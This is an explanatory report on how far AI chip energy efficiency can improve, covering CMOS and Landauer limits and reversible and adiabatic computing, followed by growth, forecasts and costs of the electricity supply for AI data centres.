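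**Switches per FLOP.** Ho and colleagues estimate 30 to 3,000 switches per FLOP. They start from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier with 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 to allow for some streamlining. The lower estimate assumes that about a tenth of these switch at any one time, as is typical for a chip. The upper estimate assumes that all of them switch and adds a tenfold overhead for the circuits that control the arithmetic. That overhead is realistic, since the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times the 4,800 a bare multiplier would need.

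The capacitance of chip wires has stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre in industry roadmaps since 2007. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal, and spacing wires further apart makes the chip bigger. Better insulation could reduce capacitance by at most a factor of four. The lower end of the range still assumes a tenfold reduction, which is generous. Ho and colleagues estimate that each switching transistor in the H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the spacing between transistor gates, and assume that wire length will shrink in proportion to that spacing.

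The energy used in a chip's wires depends on the square of the voltage, so going from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would cut it 36-fold. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its current when on is then only about four times its current when off, which makes complex logic very hard to run reliably. Some researchers put the practical minimum at 0.2 or even 0.5 volts.

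At the midpoints, the transistors use 1.7 × 10^-19 × 300 = 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation. The wires use 6.3 × 10^-11 × 4.9 × 10^-8 × 300 × 0.06, or about 5.5 × 10^-17 joules. The total is 1.07 × 10^-16 joules, so the ceiling is about 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule.

The published average is only about half that, at 4.7 × 10^15. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and took the geometric mean of the results. This lowers the average because the total energy is the sum of what the transistors and the wires use. Suppose each uses one unit. If the wires use ten times as much, the total rises from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5. If they use a tenth as much, the total falls only to 1.1, a factor of about 1.8, because the transistors still use one unit. A tenfold increase in either part therefore changes the total by a larger factor than a tenfold decrease. Capacitance, wire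 length and voltage also vary together to some extent in the simulation, which widens the spread and strengthens this effect.

The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction, so the ceiling could easily be 10^15 or 2 × 10^16.

### How much room is left

All those figures are for 4-bit operations. To convert the ceiling to 16 bits for comparison with the H100, Ho and colleagues assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, since multiplying two 16-bit numbers the simple way takes 256 one-bit products and multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 16. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the ceiling falls to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. Allowing for the uncertainty, they estimate that efficiency could improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000.

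Chips have used little of that room since. At 16-bit precision, the B200 is 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, which leaves room for a further improvement of about 130 times. Rubin is slightly less efficient than the B200.

At 4 bits there seems to be even more room for improvement, since Rubin is about 310 times below the ceiling. The gap is wider than at 16 bits because shortening numbers saves less energy on real chips than the square rule predicts. Going from 16 bits to 4 should cut the energy per operation by a factor of 16, but on Rubin it cuts it by a factor of only about nine. Much of a chip's energy evidently goes into things other than multiplying.

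The model may be too optimistic because it includes the short wires around the arithmetic circuits but leaves out memory access. By the paper's figures, fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules on present hardware, so fetching a 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 500 16-bit operations. Chips reduce the energy spent on fetching by using each number many times once they have it, but no processor can avoid memory altogether.

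The model also excludes analogue circuits, computing with light, carbon nanotube wires and designs that do arithmetic inside the memory. Switching to any of these could change the limit, so the estimate is best read as applying to the present way of building chips.

### From erasures to arithmetic

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought accepts the factor of about 200 for current technology and then considers how efficient any irreversible computer could be. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, so the answer depends on how many bits each operation erases.

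Forethought assumes ten. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so 16 bits go in, 8 come out and 8 disappear. Intermediate steps add a little more. Ten erasures per operation gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^13 that Forethought takes as today's efficiency. (That baseline was about double what the B200 could do in dense 8-bit arithmetic at the time. Rubin has nearly caught up with it.)

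Ten is too low for any ordinary circuit, because each irreversible gate erases information. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) lists gate counts for five common 8-bit multiplier designs: 33, 49, 96, 344 and 384. The lowest counts are hard to believe, since the 4-bit multiplier in the CMOS model needs 64 gates. Scaling that design up to 8 bits takes about 320 gates, close to the two highest counts.

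If each gate erases about one bit, a multiplier with 340 gates releases at least 10^-18 joules per multiplication, which limits it to about 10^18 FLOP per joule. A 96-gate design would raise that limit to 3.6 × 10^18. Additions need fewer gates, and AI chips do about one for every multiplication, so the average limit could be up to twice as high. Forethought's figure is therefore around 10 to 30 times too high for conventional logic. Getting down to ten erasures would require an unconventional computer that does nearly all the steps inside each multiplication reversibly.

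This correction still leaves a gap of about five orders of magnitude between Rubin and the Landauer limit, and CMOS cannot close most of it. For 8-bit operations, the CMOS ceiling is about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, nearly 30,000 times below Forethought's unrounded figure. At the midpoints, an 8-bit operation takes 1,200 transistor switches instead of ten erasures, a factor of 120, and each switch releases 60 times the Landauer minimum. Wires double the total energy, and averaging over the uncertainty doubles it again.

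### Is the brain more efficient?

People often use the brain as evidence that computers could be far more efficient. It runs on about 20 watts. Sharma cites estimates that it performs 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which would be 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) gives higher figures of 10^18 operations per second and 4 × 10^16 operations per joule.

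On these figures, the brain is between 3 and 2,600 times as efficient as Rubin doing 4-bit arithmetic at its peak. Four bits is a reasonable comparison because, as Ho and colleagues note, it is in line with estimates of the brain's own precision. The CMOS ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 falls inside the brain's range, so ordinary chips might eventually be nearly 100 times as efficient as the brain, or they might reach only a ninth of its efficiency.

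The disagreement is over what to count as an operation, so better measurements of the brain's energy use wouldn't settle it. Estimates are low if they count only the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and much higher if they also include the processing inside each cell's branches and slower chemical changes. The brain proves that 20 watts is enough for human thought, but this is evidence about useful work per joule and doesn't show how many FLOP a joule can power.

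### When would chips reach the ceiling?

The formula for reaching a ceiling at constant growth applies here too. These are the years in which chips would get there, starting from the best chips of 2026:

| Ceiling | Room left | 30% a year | 40% a year | 55% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, 16-bit | 130 times | 2045 | 2040 | 2037 |
| CMOS, 4-bit | 310 times | 2048 | 2043 | 2039 |
| Landauer, 8-bit, 340 gates | 130,000 times | 2071 | 2061 | 2053 |
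| Landauer, 8-bit, ten erasures | 4 million times | 2084 | 2071 | 2061 |

If CMOS improves by 40% a year, it reaches its limit between 2040 and 2043. The factor-of-five uncertainty in the model shifts those dates by about five years in either direction. The last two rows apply only if another technology replaces CMOS when it reaches its limit and improves at the same rate, which is not guaranteed.

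Steady improvement all the way to the ceiling is unlikely, though. In the 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues use, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, the voltage falls only to 0.6 volts, and the capacitance of wires does not fall at all. In the wire half of the model, these changes reduce the energy per wire by a factor of just 1.7 in 15 years, or under 4% a year. Growth of 40% a year over the same period would require a factor of about 150. Designers would have to make up nearly all of the difference with simpler circuits that switch fewer transistors and charge fewer wires per operation, or else beat the roadmap by a wide margin.

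Efficiency may therefore stop contributing much to the growth of computing well before chips reach any physical limit.

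## Can reversible computing use less energy than the Landauer limit?

In principle, it can, because the limit applies only to erasing bits. A computer that erased no bits could use arbitrarily little energy per operation if it ran slowly enough. In practice, the most complete reversible chip built so far uses about 30% less energy than an ordinary one, but ordinary circuits still use tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit each time they switch. Running slowly is also expensive, because the same work requires more chips. Reversible computing therefore makes sense mainly where power is scarce and chips are cheap.

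### A gate that loses nothing

The Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, does the job of an ordinary AND gate without destroying information. It has three inputs, a, b and c. It passes a and b through unchanged, and flips c only if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, the third output is a AND b:

| Input (a, b, c) | Output of the Toffoli gate | Output of an ordinary AND gate |
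|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The Toffoli gate gives a different output for each input, so the input can always be recovered from the output. Running the gate a second time undoes it, turning 1, 1, 1 back into 1, 1, 0. If c starts at 1 instead of 0, the third output is NOT (a AND b), and that operation alone is enough to build any logic circuit.

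The drawback is that unneeded bits accumulate, because each gate needs a fresh 0 or 1 for c and leaves a and b behind after the circuit has finished with them. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), Landauer considered a computer that never deleted anything and decided it was a dead end, because the records would soon fill its memory.

### Clearing the record without erasing it

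Bennett found a way round this in 1973:

1. Run the computation forward, keeping a record of everything an ordinary computer would throw away.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the computation backward, so that each step undoes its own part of the record.

At the end of the computation, the machine holds the original input and the answer, and the rest of its memory is blank again. In an example from the magazine Works in Progress, a machine adding 3 and 5 keeps enough information to work back from 8 to the original numbers.

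This takes about twice as long as an ordinary computation, and the record can get very large before the machine clears it. If each step adds one bit, a computation of 10^15 steps needs 125 terabytes.

In 1989 Bennett showed how to save most of that memory by spending more time. The method splits the computation into segments and saves a snapshot of the memory after each one. With two segments, the machine runs the first and saves a snapshot, runs the second and saves another, then runs the first backward to clear the first snapshot. That makes three runs instead of two. Nesting the procedure, so that each segment is itself split in the same way, saves more memory but takes more runs. For a computation of 1,024 segments, the options include:

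| Levels of nesting | Segment runs | Most snapshots held at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 3,969 | 63 |
| 5 | 16,807 | 16 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 11 |

Each run also includes a backward pass to clear the segment's own record, which doubles the time. In general, a computation that uses T steps and S bits of memory needs roughly S × log T bits of memory to run reversibly, and its running time grows slightly faster than T.

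The amount of hardware a job ties up depends on memory multiplied by time. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) conjectures that no general method does better than Bennett's on that measure. If so, the overhead could determine whether reversible general-purpose processors ever become cost-effective.

AI may avoid the worst overheads of reversible computing because it repeats a few simple operations, for which engineers can design efficient reversible circuits by hand. A machine can also save energy while still erasing some information. For example, it could run a thousand steps reversibly, keep the result and then erase one old snapshot of its state. If the snapshot is small, the average energy per step could still be well below the energy needed to erase a bit at every step.

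### What still has to be erased

Sandia National Laboratories (2022) describes reversible computing as avoiding the erasure of "known or correlated information", meaning bits that the machine could work out from other bits it still holds. A reversible computer can't uncompute bits that it can't work out this way, such as random noise from a camera or microphone. Reusing the memory that holds them requires erasing them, which releases heat.

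Correcting errors has the same effect, because it leaves behind a record of which operations failed. If one operation in a million fails at random, this record contains about 0.00002 bits of information per operation, so the minimum heat from erasing it is about 1/50,000 of the minimum from erasing one bit per operation. Reaching that minimum would require compressing the record first. A circuit that overwrote a check bit after every operation would release far more heat.

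A machine can uncompute results it no longer needs, but only if it still has the inputs, and doing so takes as long as computing them did. If the computation included random choices, as it usually does when a language model picks the next word, the machine must eventually erase those choices. But they take up very little memory. If a model does 10^12 operations to produce a word and stores the word as a 17-bit number, it has to erase only 17 bits for every 10^12 operations. Unavoidable erasures would therefore not prevent AI from using far less energy per operation than the Landauer limit allows for ordinary circuits.

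### Why slow switching saves energy

Avoiding erasure isn't enough to save energy. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* points out that a logically reversible computer built with current technology would presumably still dissipate energy. Its example of a machine that dissipates none is an imaginary computer made of frictionless billiard balls.

Most of the heat in a real chip comes from charging and discharging wires and transistors. An ordinary circuit charges them by connecting them directly to a supply at full voltage V. The resistance in the path then turns ½CV² into heat, whatever its value, where C is the capacitance being charged. Discharging turns another ½CV² into heat.

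Adiabatic circuits avoid most of this by raising the supply voltage gradually, over a time t. The charge CV then flows as a steady current of CV/t. A current I flowing through a resistance R produces I²R of heat per second, so over the whole time t the loss is

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

RC is roughly the time the circuit would take to charge by itself, and the formula holds when t is much longer than that. If t is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of the ordinary ½CV². Doubling t halves the loss. When the supply voltage comes back down, the charge flows back into the supply and can be used in the next cycle.

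An adiabatic circuit can recover its charge only if its logic is reversible. To return the charge, the circuit must open the right path, which depends on whether the bit is 0 or 1. If it has already lost the information that determines the bit, it can't choose the path and has to dump the charge. Thornton (2026) explains in *RENESIS* that erasing a bit in an adiabatic circuit therefore releases the full switching energy, which he puts at about a million times the Landauer limit, kT ln 2. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) expect the typical energy of a logic signal to stop falling at around 2 × 10^-16 joules by 2030, which is still 70,000 times the Landauer limit. Reversible logic could therefore save energy long before chips approach that limit.

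Slowing down doesn't help forever, because transistors leak current even when they are off. Thornton gives the energy per cycle as the sum of three parts:

energy = (RC/t) × CV² + fixed losses + leakage power × t

The total is lowest at the speed where the first and last parts are equal, and running slower than that uses more energy. According to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021), the lowest achievable loss is proportional to the square root of the ratio between the device's natural switching time and its leakage time. To be ten times more efficient at its best speed, a device therefore has to leak 100 times more slowly and run ten times slower.

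Adiabatic circuits have other disadvantages. They usually carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices. They also charge every part of the circuit on every cycle, whereas an ordinary circuit uses switching energy only where a value changes. If a tenth of an ordinary circuit charges in a given cycle, an adiabatic version has to recover 90% of its energy to match the ordinary circuit's energy use.

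Norton argues that every molecular-scale step dissipates several kT. If he is right, reversible circuits could never dissipate less than that per step, however slowly they ran. The control run in Jun and colleagues' experiment suggests otherwise.

### When slow chips are worth buying

Suppose an operation on an ordinary chip costs H for hardware and E for energy. E includes cooling and power equipment, since a chip that draws fewer watts needs less of both. An adiabatic chip with twice as many devices costs 2H per operation at full speed. Assume that it uses as much energy as the ordinary chip at that speed. If it runs s times slower, each operation occupies the hardware s times as long but uses 1/s of the energy:

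cost per operation = 2H × s + E / s

The cost is lowest when the two terms are equal, at s = √(E/2H), unless this is below 1, in which case full speed is cheapest. If an operation on the ordinary chip costs 100 in total, the results are:

| Energy's share of the ordinary chip's cost | Best slowdown | Cost on the adiabatic chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 190 |
| 50% | none | 150 |
| 90% | 2.1 times | 85 |
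| 99% | 7 times | 28 |

The adiabatic chip is cheaper only if energy makes up more than about 85% of the ordinary chip's cost. If it needed no extra devices, the threshold would still be 50%. Energy is a much smaller share of the cost of AI computing today, so a company that could buy as much power as it wanted would lose money by switching.

The calculation changes if no more power is available. Together, N adiabatic chips that each run s times slower do N/s times as much computing as one chip at full speed and use N/s² times as much power. Keeping power at the level of one full-speed chip requires s = √N, so total computing rises by a factor of √N. Getting 100 times more computing from the same power would therefore take 10,000 times as many chips, each running 100 times slower.

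Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the reversible-chip company Vaire Computing, derived the same square-root relationship in her thesis, *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021). She proved that no system, classical or quantum, can compute faster than a rate proportional to √(power × mass of the computer). The rate of an irreversible computer is proportional to power.

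Reversible computing therefore weakens the limit that power places on computing, but does not remove it. If the world's power for computing stopped growing and irreversible chips had reached their best efficiency, irreversible computing would stop growing too. Reversible computing would still grow by 14% a year if the number of chips kept rising 30% a year and each ran more slowly, until leakage made it pointless to slow them further.

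AI suits this approach because it splits into many calculations that chips can do at the same time. According to Quanta Magazine, slow chips might also need less cooling, so engineers could pack them closer together and save time and energy on moving data. But the chips still have to exchange results. According to Earley's thesis, the time an exchange takes rises with the square of the slowdown, so running a machine ten times slower could make exchanges between its parts take 100 times longer. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) extends this result from molecular machines to other reversible computers, including quantum ones. Designers could use more energy to speed up the exchanges, but that would reduce the energy saving.

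### What engineers have built

Engineers have been making adiabatic chips for decades. According to *Reversible Computing with Fast, Fully Static, Fully Adiabatic CMOS* (2020), Saed Younis and Tom Knight demonstrated the first fully adiabatic design for CMOS logic in 1993. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then built reversible processors. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (2023) cites measurements by Amirante and colleagues showing a roughly fivefold energy saving in adiabatic circuits. But interest faded in the 2000s, when ordinary chips were still improving quickly.

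The power supply is a long-standing problem because it has to produce smoothly rising and falling voltages and take the returned energy back, and it can easily waste all the energy the logic saves. Frank, who now works at Vaire, told Science News that the company's Ice River chip is the first to combine reversible logic with such a supply on the chip itself (*This experimental computer chip reuses energy*). In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

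Vaire measures its progress by the recovery factor, which is the energy the logic handles divided by the energy it loses per cycle. An ordinary chip has a recovery factor of 1. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* gives the share of energy recovered as 1 − 1/(recovery factor). Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in EE Times, gives a factor of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for a simple bank of capacitors. The adder therefore recovers 29% of the energy and the capacitors recover 44%. Both fall short of the 50% that Vaire's simulations had predicted, according to Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*.

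A factor of 1.41 equals about one year of ordinary progress if AI chips keep improving by 40% a year. Ice River also ran at 500 megahertz, less than a third of the H100's clock speed, and its logic consisted of simple adders and shift registers. Vaire had put most of its effort into the power supply. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still had a challenge ahead.

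Vaire planned a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028, according to *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025). Its second chip was meant to compete with ordinary chips on performance, power and area. But in April 2026, Peddie still described Vaire's silicon as a proof of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*. The news list on Vaire's website, which runs to September 2026, includes no results from a second chip.

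Adiabatic computing is also limited by a lack of design software, and engineers have mostly laid out the circuits by hand. Thornton's RENESIS software, released in August 2026, automatically converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible adiabatic ones. He doubts that adiabatic circuits will make good general-purpose processors, but thinks they suit the kind of repetitive arithmetic that AI accelerators do.

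The case for much larger savings rests on models. Frank and Edwards start from an industry forecast for transistors in 2037, in which ordinary switching takes 2.4 × 10^-16 joules per event. Lowering the voltage to 0.245 volts cuts this to 4 × 10^-17 joules, and adiabatic switching at that voltage cuts it another 400-fold, to about 10^-19 joules, which is still 34 times the Landauer limit. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes very low power per chip and leaves out some leakage and all the extra circuitry that reversible designs need. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate of the CMOS limit, so such designs could be more efficient than that limit allows.

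Superconducting circuits, which carry current without resistance, may get closer to the Landauer limit. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) estimates that flipping a single superconducting memory bit takes five times as much energy as the limit. But the bit operates at −269 °C, where the limit is much lower than at room temperature. If the estimate is relative to that lower limit, the total energy including cooling would be five times the room-temperature limit, even with an ideal refrigerator.

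Adiabatic superconducting circuits also have to run slowly to save energy. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) proposes avoiding this limitation by using a system's momentum to carry it from one state to the other. Some of the designs it models swap 0 and 1 using less than kT ln 2 of energy, which the Landauer limit allows because a swap erases no information.

### Quantum limits on speed

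Quantum mechanics limits the speed of every computer, reversible or not. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system can move between fully distinguishable states at most 4E/h times a second, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. That allows 6 × 10^33 changes per second for every joule. A reversible computer could reuse this energy, so the bound limits its speed but not its efficiency. A circuit holding 2 × 10^-16 joules could switch about 10^18 times a second, hundreds of millions of times faster than the clock of a present chip.

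The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the bound to a one-kilogram computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). If all its mass became energy available for computing, it could do about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. The world's AI chips did about 10^22 operations a second in 2025, so at 30% growth a year they would take about 250 years to match it. Lloyd's computer would be a ball of radiation and particles at hundreds of millions of degrees, which nobody knows how to build or control.

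## How fast is the power supply for AI growing, and how fast could it grow?

The power supply for AI chips roughly doubled in 2025. Added power accounts for about 70% of the recent growth in AI computing, and better chips account for the rest. Companies now wait years for grid connections, turbines and other equipment, but no law of physics requires these delays. If robots did the construction with present technology, the total power supply might double every year or every few years.

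### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes the most widely used figures on data centres' electricity use. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. One gigawatt running all year comes to 8.76 TWh, so data centres drew an average of 55 gigawatts. They accounted for 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

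Most of this electricity goes to non-AI uses such as websites, video and company software. The IEA tracks "AI-focused" data centres separately and found that their electricity use rose 50% in 2025. It expects their use to triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *IEA*, which implies about 155 TWh in 2025. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, the IEA analyst Kauf (2026) projects that electricity use will triple at AI centres and grow 40% at conventional ones by 2030. For the total to reach 950 TWh at those rates, AI centres must have used about 170 TWh in 2025.

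AI-focused centres use about a third of data-centre electricity, an average of 18 or 19 gigawatts. Counting all data-centre electricity as AI's would overstate AI's use about threefold. Older figures are now too low. Forethought put AI's share of world electricity at 0.1–0.3% in March 2025, and it is now between 0.5% and 0.6%.

Epoch AI estimates how much power AI data centres would draw if every AI chip sold ran at maximum power at once. It multiplies the number of chips sold by each chip's maximum power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The result for the end of 2025 is about 30 gigawatts, of which the chips themselves account for 11.8. Business Today (2026) misreported this as power that AI data centres "were using". The multiplier is uncertain, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses a factor of roughly two, which would give about 24 gigawatts. Most of Epoch AI's chip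 counts could also be off by a factor of 1.5 either way.

The two approaches give fairly similar estimates of the level of power. Capacity roughly doubled during 2025, so it averaged about 21 gigawatts over the year, and some of the chips sold had not yet been installed. The growth rates are harder to reconcile, since the IEA reports that AI-focused data centres used only 50% more electricity. New sites fill with servers gradually, which would explain some of the gap but perhaps not all of it.

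### More power or better chips?

Growth in computing is growth in power multiplied by growth in efficiency. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. Chips have been getting about 40% more efficient each year, so power must have grown by a factor of 3/1.4, or about 2.1. On a logarithmic scale, power accounted for 69% of the growth and efficiency for 31%.

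Records for the largest single AI data centre give nearly the same split between power and efficiency. Since 2024, the record for computing has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months. Computing has therefore grown by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by 2.3, so computing per unit of power has grown by a factor of 1.43 a year.

OpenAI's data centres went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing grew about fourfold a year while its power tripled. (It worked out the computing from the power and the chips' specifications, so this isn't an independent check.)

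At these rates, AI computing would still double every year without better chips, but it would grow only 40% a year without more power.

### Forecasts to 2030 and 2035

In April 2025 the IEA expected data centres to use about 945 TWh in 2030. Its *Energy demand from AI* puts the growth rate at 15% a year from 2024. The agency's 2026 update projected 950 TWh. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects roughly 1,000 TWh in the Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on governments' existing and stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The forecast therefore rose by only about 6% during a year and a half of record investment. The IEA attributes this to equipment shortages, which make faster growth before 2030 less likely however much companies want to spend. It thinks use after 2030 could be higher than its central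 projection.

The 2025 forecast included three alternative cases. "Lift-Off" assumes faster AI adoption and fewer bottlenecks, "High Efficiency" assumes better hardware and software, and "Headwinds" assumes slower adoption and more delays. The top of the range for 2035 was about 4.4% of world electricity, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*.

The usual source for the United States is the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which bases its estimates on shipments of servers and chips. It projects that data centres will use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity in 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* (2026). *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives a range for AI alone of 53–76 TWh in 2024 and 165–326 TWh in 2028.

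Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a much higher figure of 100 gigawatts, which US AI data centres could need by 2030 if the trend continues. For comparison, all of US industry drew an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

| Forecast | Covers | Electricity per year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | All data centres, world, 2030 | 945 TWh | 108 GW average |
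| IEA, November 2026 | All data centres, world, 2030 | 1,000 TWh | 114 GW average |
| IEA, 2026 | AI-focused centres, world, 2030 | 465 TWh | 53 GW average |
| Litowitz and colleagues | AI, US, 2028 | 165–326 TWh | 19–37 GW average |
| Ostrovsky | AI, US, 2030 | – | 100 GW demand |

The United States hosts an estimated 50–60% of the world's AI computing, so 100 gigawatts there would mean 170 to 200 worldwide. Even at an average of 80% of capacity, those sites would use two and a half to three times as much electricity as the IEA expects. The 100-gigawatt figure is a cautious reading of the trend, because the US has 15 to 18 of today's 30 gigawatts, and doubling that every year would take it past 100 in 2028.

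Company plans suggest that the IEA's figure for AI is too low, at least for the next year or two. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, a combined increase of 7 to 9 gigawatts. On the IEA's path, AI-focused centres worldwide would add an average of about 5 gigawatts in 2026. Some of the two companies' growth is existing capacity transferred from elsewhere, as when Anthropic rented a large data centre that xAI had built. Even allowing for this, the IEA's path would leave little growth for other companies.

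### How well have past forecasts done?

Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions. In the 2010s, widely cited estimates showed data-centre energy use doubling within a decade. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that it rose only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, while the amount of computing rose 6.5-fold. Servers had become more efficient, and companies had moved work from small, wasteful server rooms to large, well-run data centres.

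US data centres used 76 TWh of electricity in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, according to estimates by the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory. In 2016 the laboratory had forecast that they would use about 73 TWh in 2020. Many people had drawn the lesson that efficiency would keep demand flat, which was also wrong.

In 2024 the errors in forecasts switched direction again. That January the IEA published a graph, reproduced by TechYes, projecting that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies would together use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. If data centres' electricity use grows 17% again in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh. Cryptocurrencies would have to use more than 430 TWh to make up the difference, several times the usual estimates. Also in 2024, Elon Musk predicted that within a year companies wouldn't find enough electricity to run all their chips. SemiAnalysis thought he was mostly right about the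 limits of physical infrastructure, but AI computing still tripled in 2025.

A forecast can also be nearly right about the amount of computing but wrong about how fast it grows. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips, reaching about 22 million after one year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock was about 20 million at the end of 2025, but that it tripled from a lower starting point.

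Energy use is hard to forecast because it depends on the gap between two growth rates. From 2010 to 2018, computing grew about 26% a year and efficiency about 25%, so energy use barely rose. Someone who predicted the growth in computing correctly but expected efficiency to grow only 15% a year would have forecast a doubling of energy use.

The two rates are now much further apart. Computing has been growing 200% a year and chip efficiency 40%, so AI's power use would still be growing even if the efficiency figure were wrong by any plausible amount. But if computing only doubled each year, power use would grow 43% a year instead of 114%. AI's power use in 2030 therefore depends mainly on how much companies spend on chips.

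Energy per task is an even worse guide. According to the IEA, it has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet total use has risen because people now use AI for work such as video generation and long agent tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Extrapolation is safest over a year or two, when companies have already ordered the equipment. Extrapolating to 2030 shows little more than what would happen if current trends continued.

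### What limits supply now

A developer can finish a data centre in two to three years, but the power system takes longer to plan and build. Kauf lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks, with timescales of two to six years. PJM, a grid operator serving much of the eastern United States, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand, according to Works in Progress. Planning offices are struggling with the number of applications, and local opposition is growing. Announced capacity is therefore a poor guide to working capacity. OpenAI's Stargate project is planned to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026.

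Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days this way. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of such projects under development or proposed in the United States, but satellite images show that only about a fifth of projects have started clearing land or building. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, so developers may wait at least as long for turbines as for a grid connection. The IEA estimates that a site making its own power needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, because it must have spare generators. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030.

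Analysts disagree about how serious the shortage is. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest limit on US computing. Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up, partly because grids have spare capacity except in the few hours when demand peaks. If data centres partly shut down at those times, cutting their annual use by 0.25% (equal to a complete stop for 22 hours), the existing US grid could free up 76 gigawatts. He concedes that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

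More power also wouldn't help a company that couldn't get chips. The IEA expects the current shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least until the end of 2027.

### Electricity is a small part of the cost

An H100 draws up to 700 watts and sold for roughly $30,000 in 2023. Running it at full power for five years costs about $3,100 in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about a tenth of the chip's price. Cooling and other equipment add to the electricity bill, but servers and buildings also add to the capital cost.

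OpenAI's more recent spending suggests that electricity makes up just under 5% of the cost of cloud computing. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, when its capacity averaged about 1.1 gigawatts. Running all of that capacity all year would use about $0.7 billion of electricity at the US industrial price of 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour that Litowitz and colleagues give. For 2026 the company planned to spend $50 billion. If it ends the year with 5 to 6 gigawatts, electricity would cost about $2.2 billion, again just under 5%.

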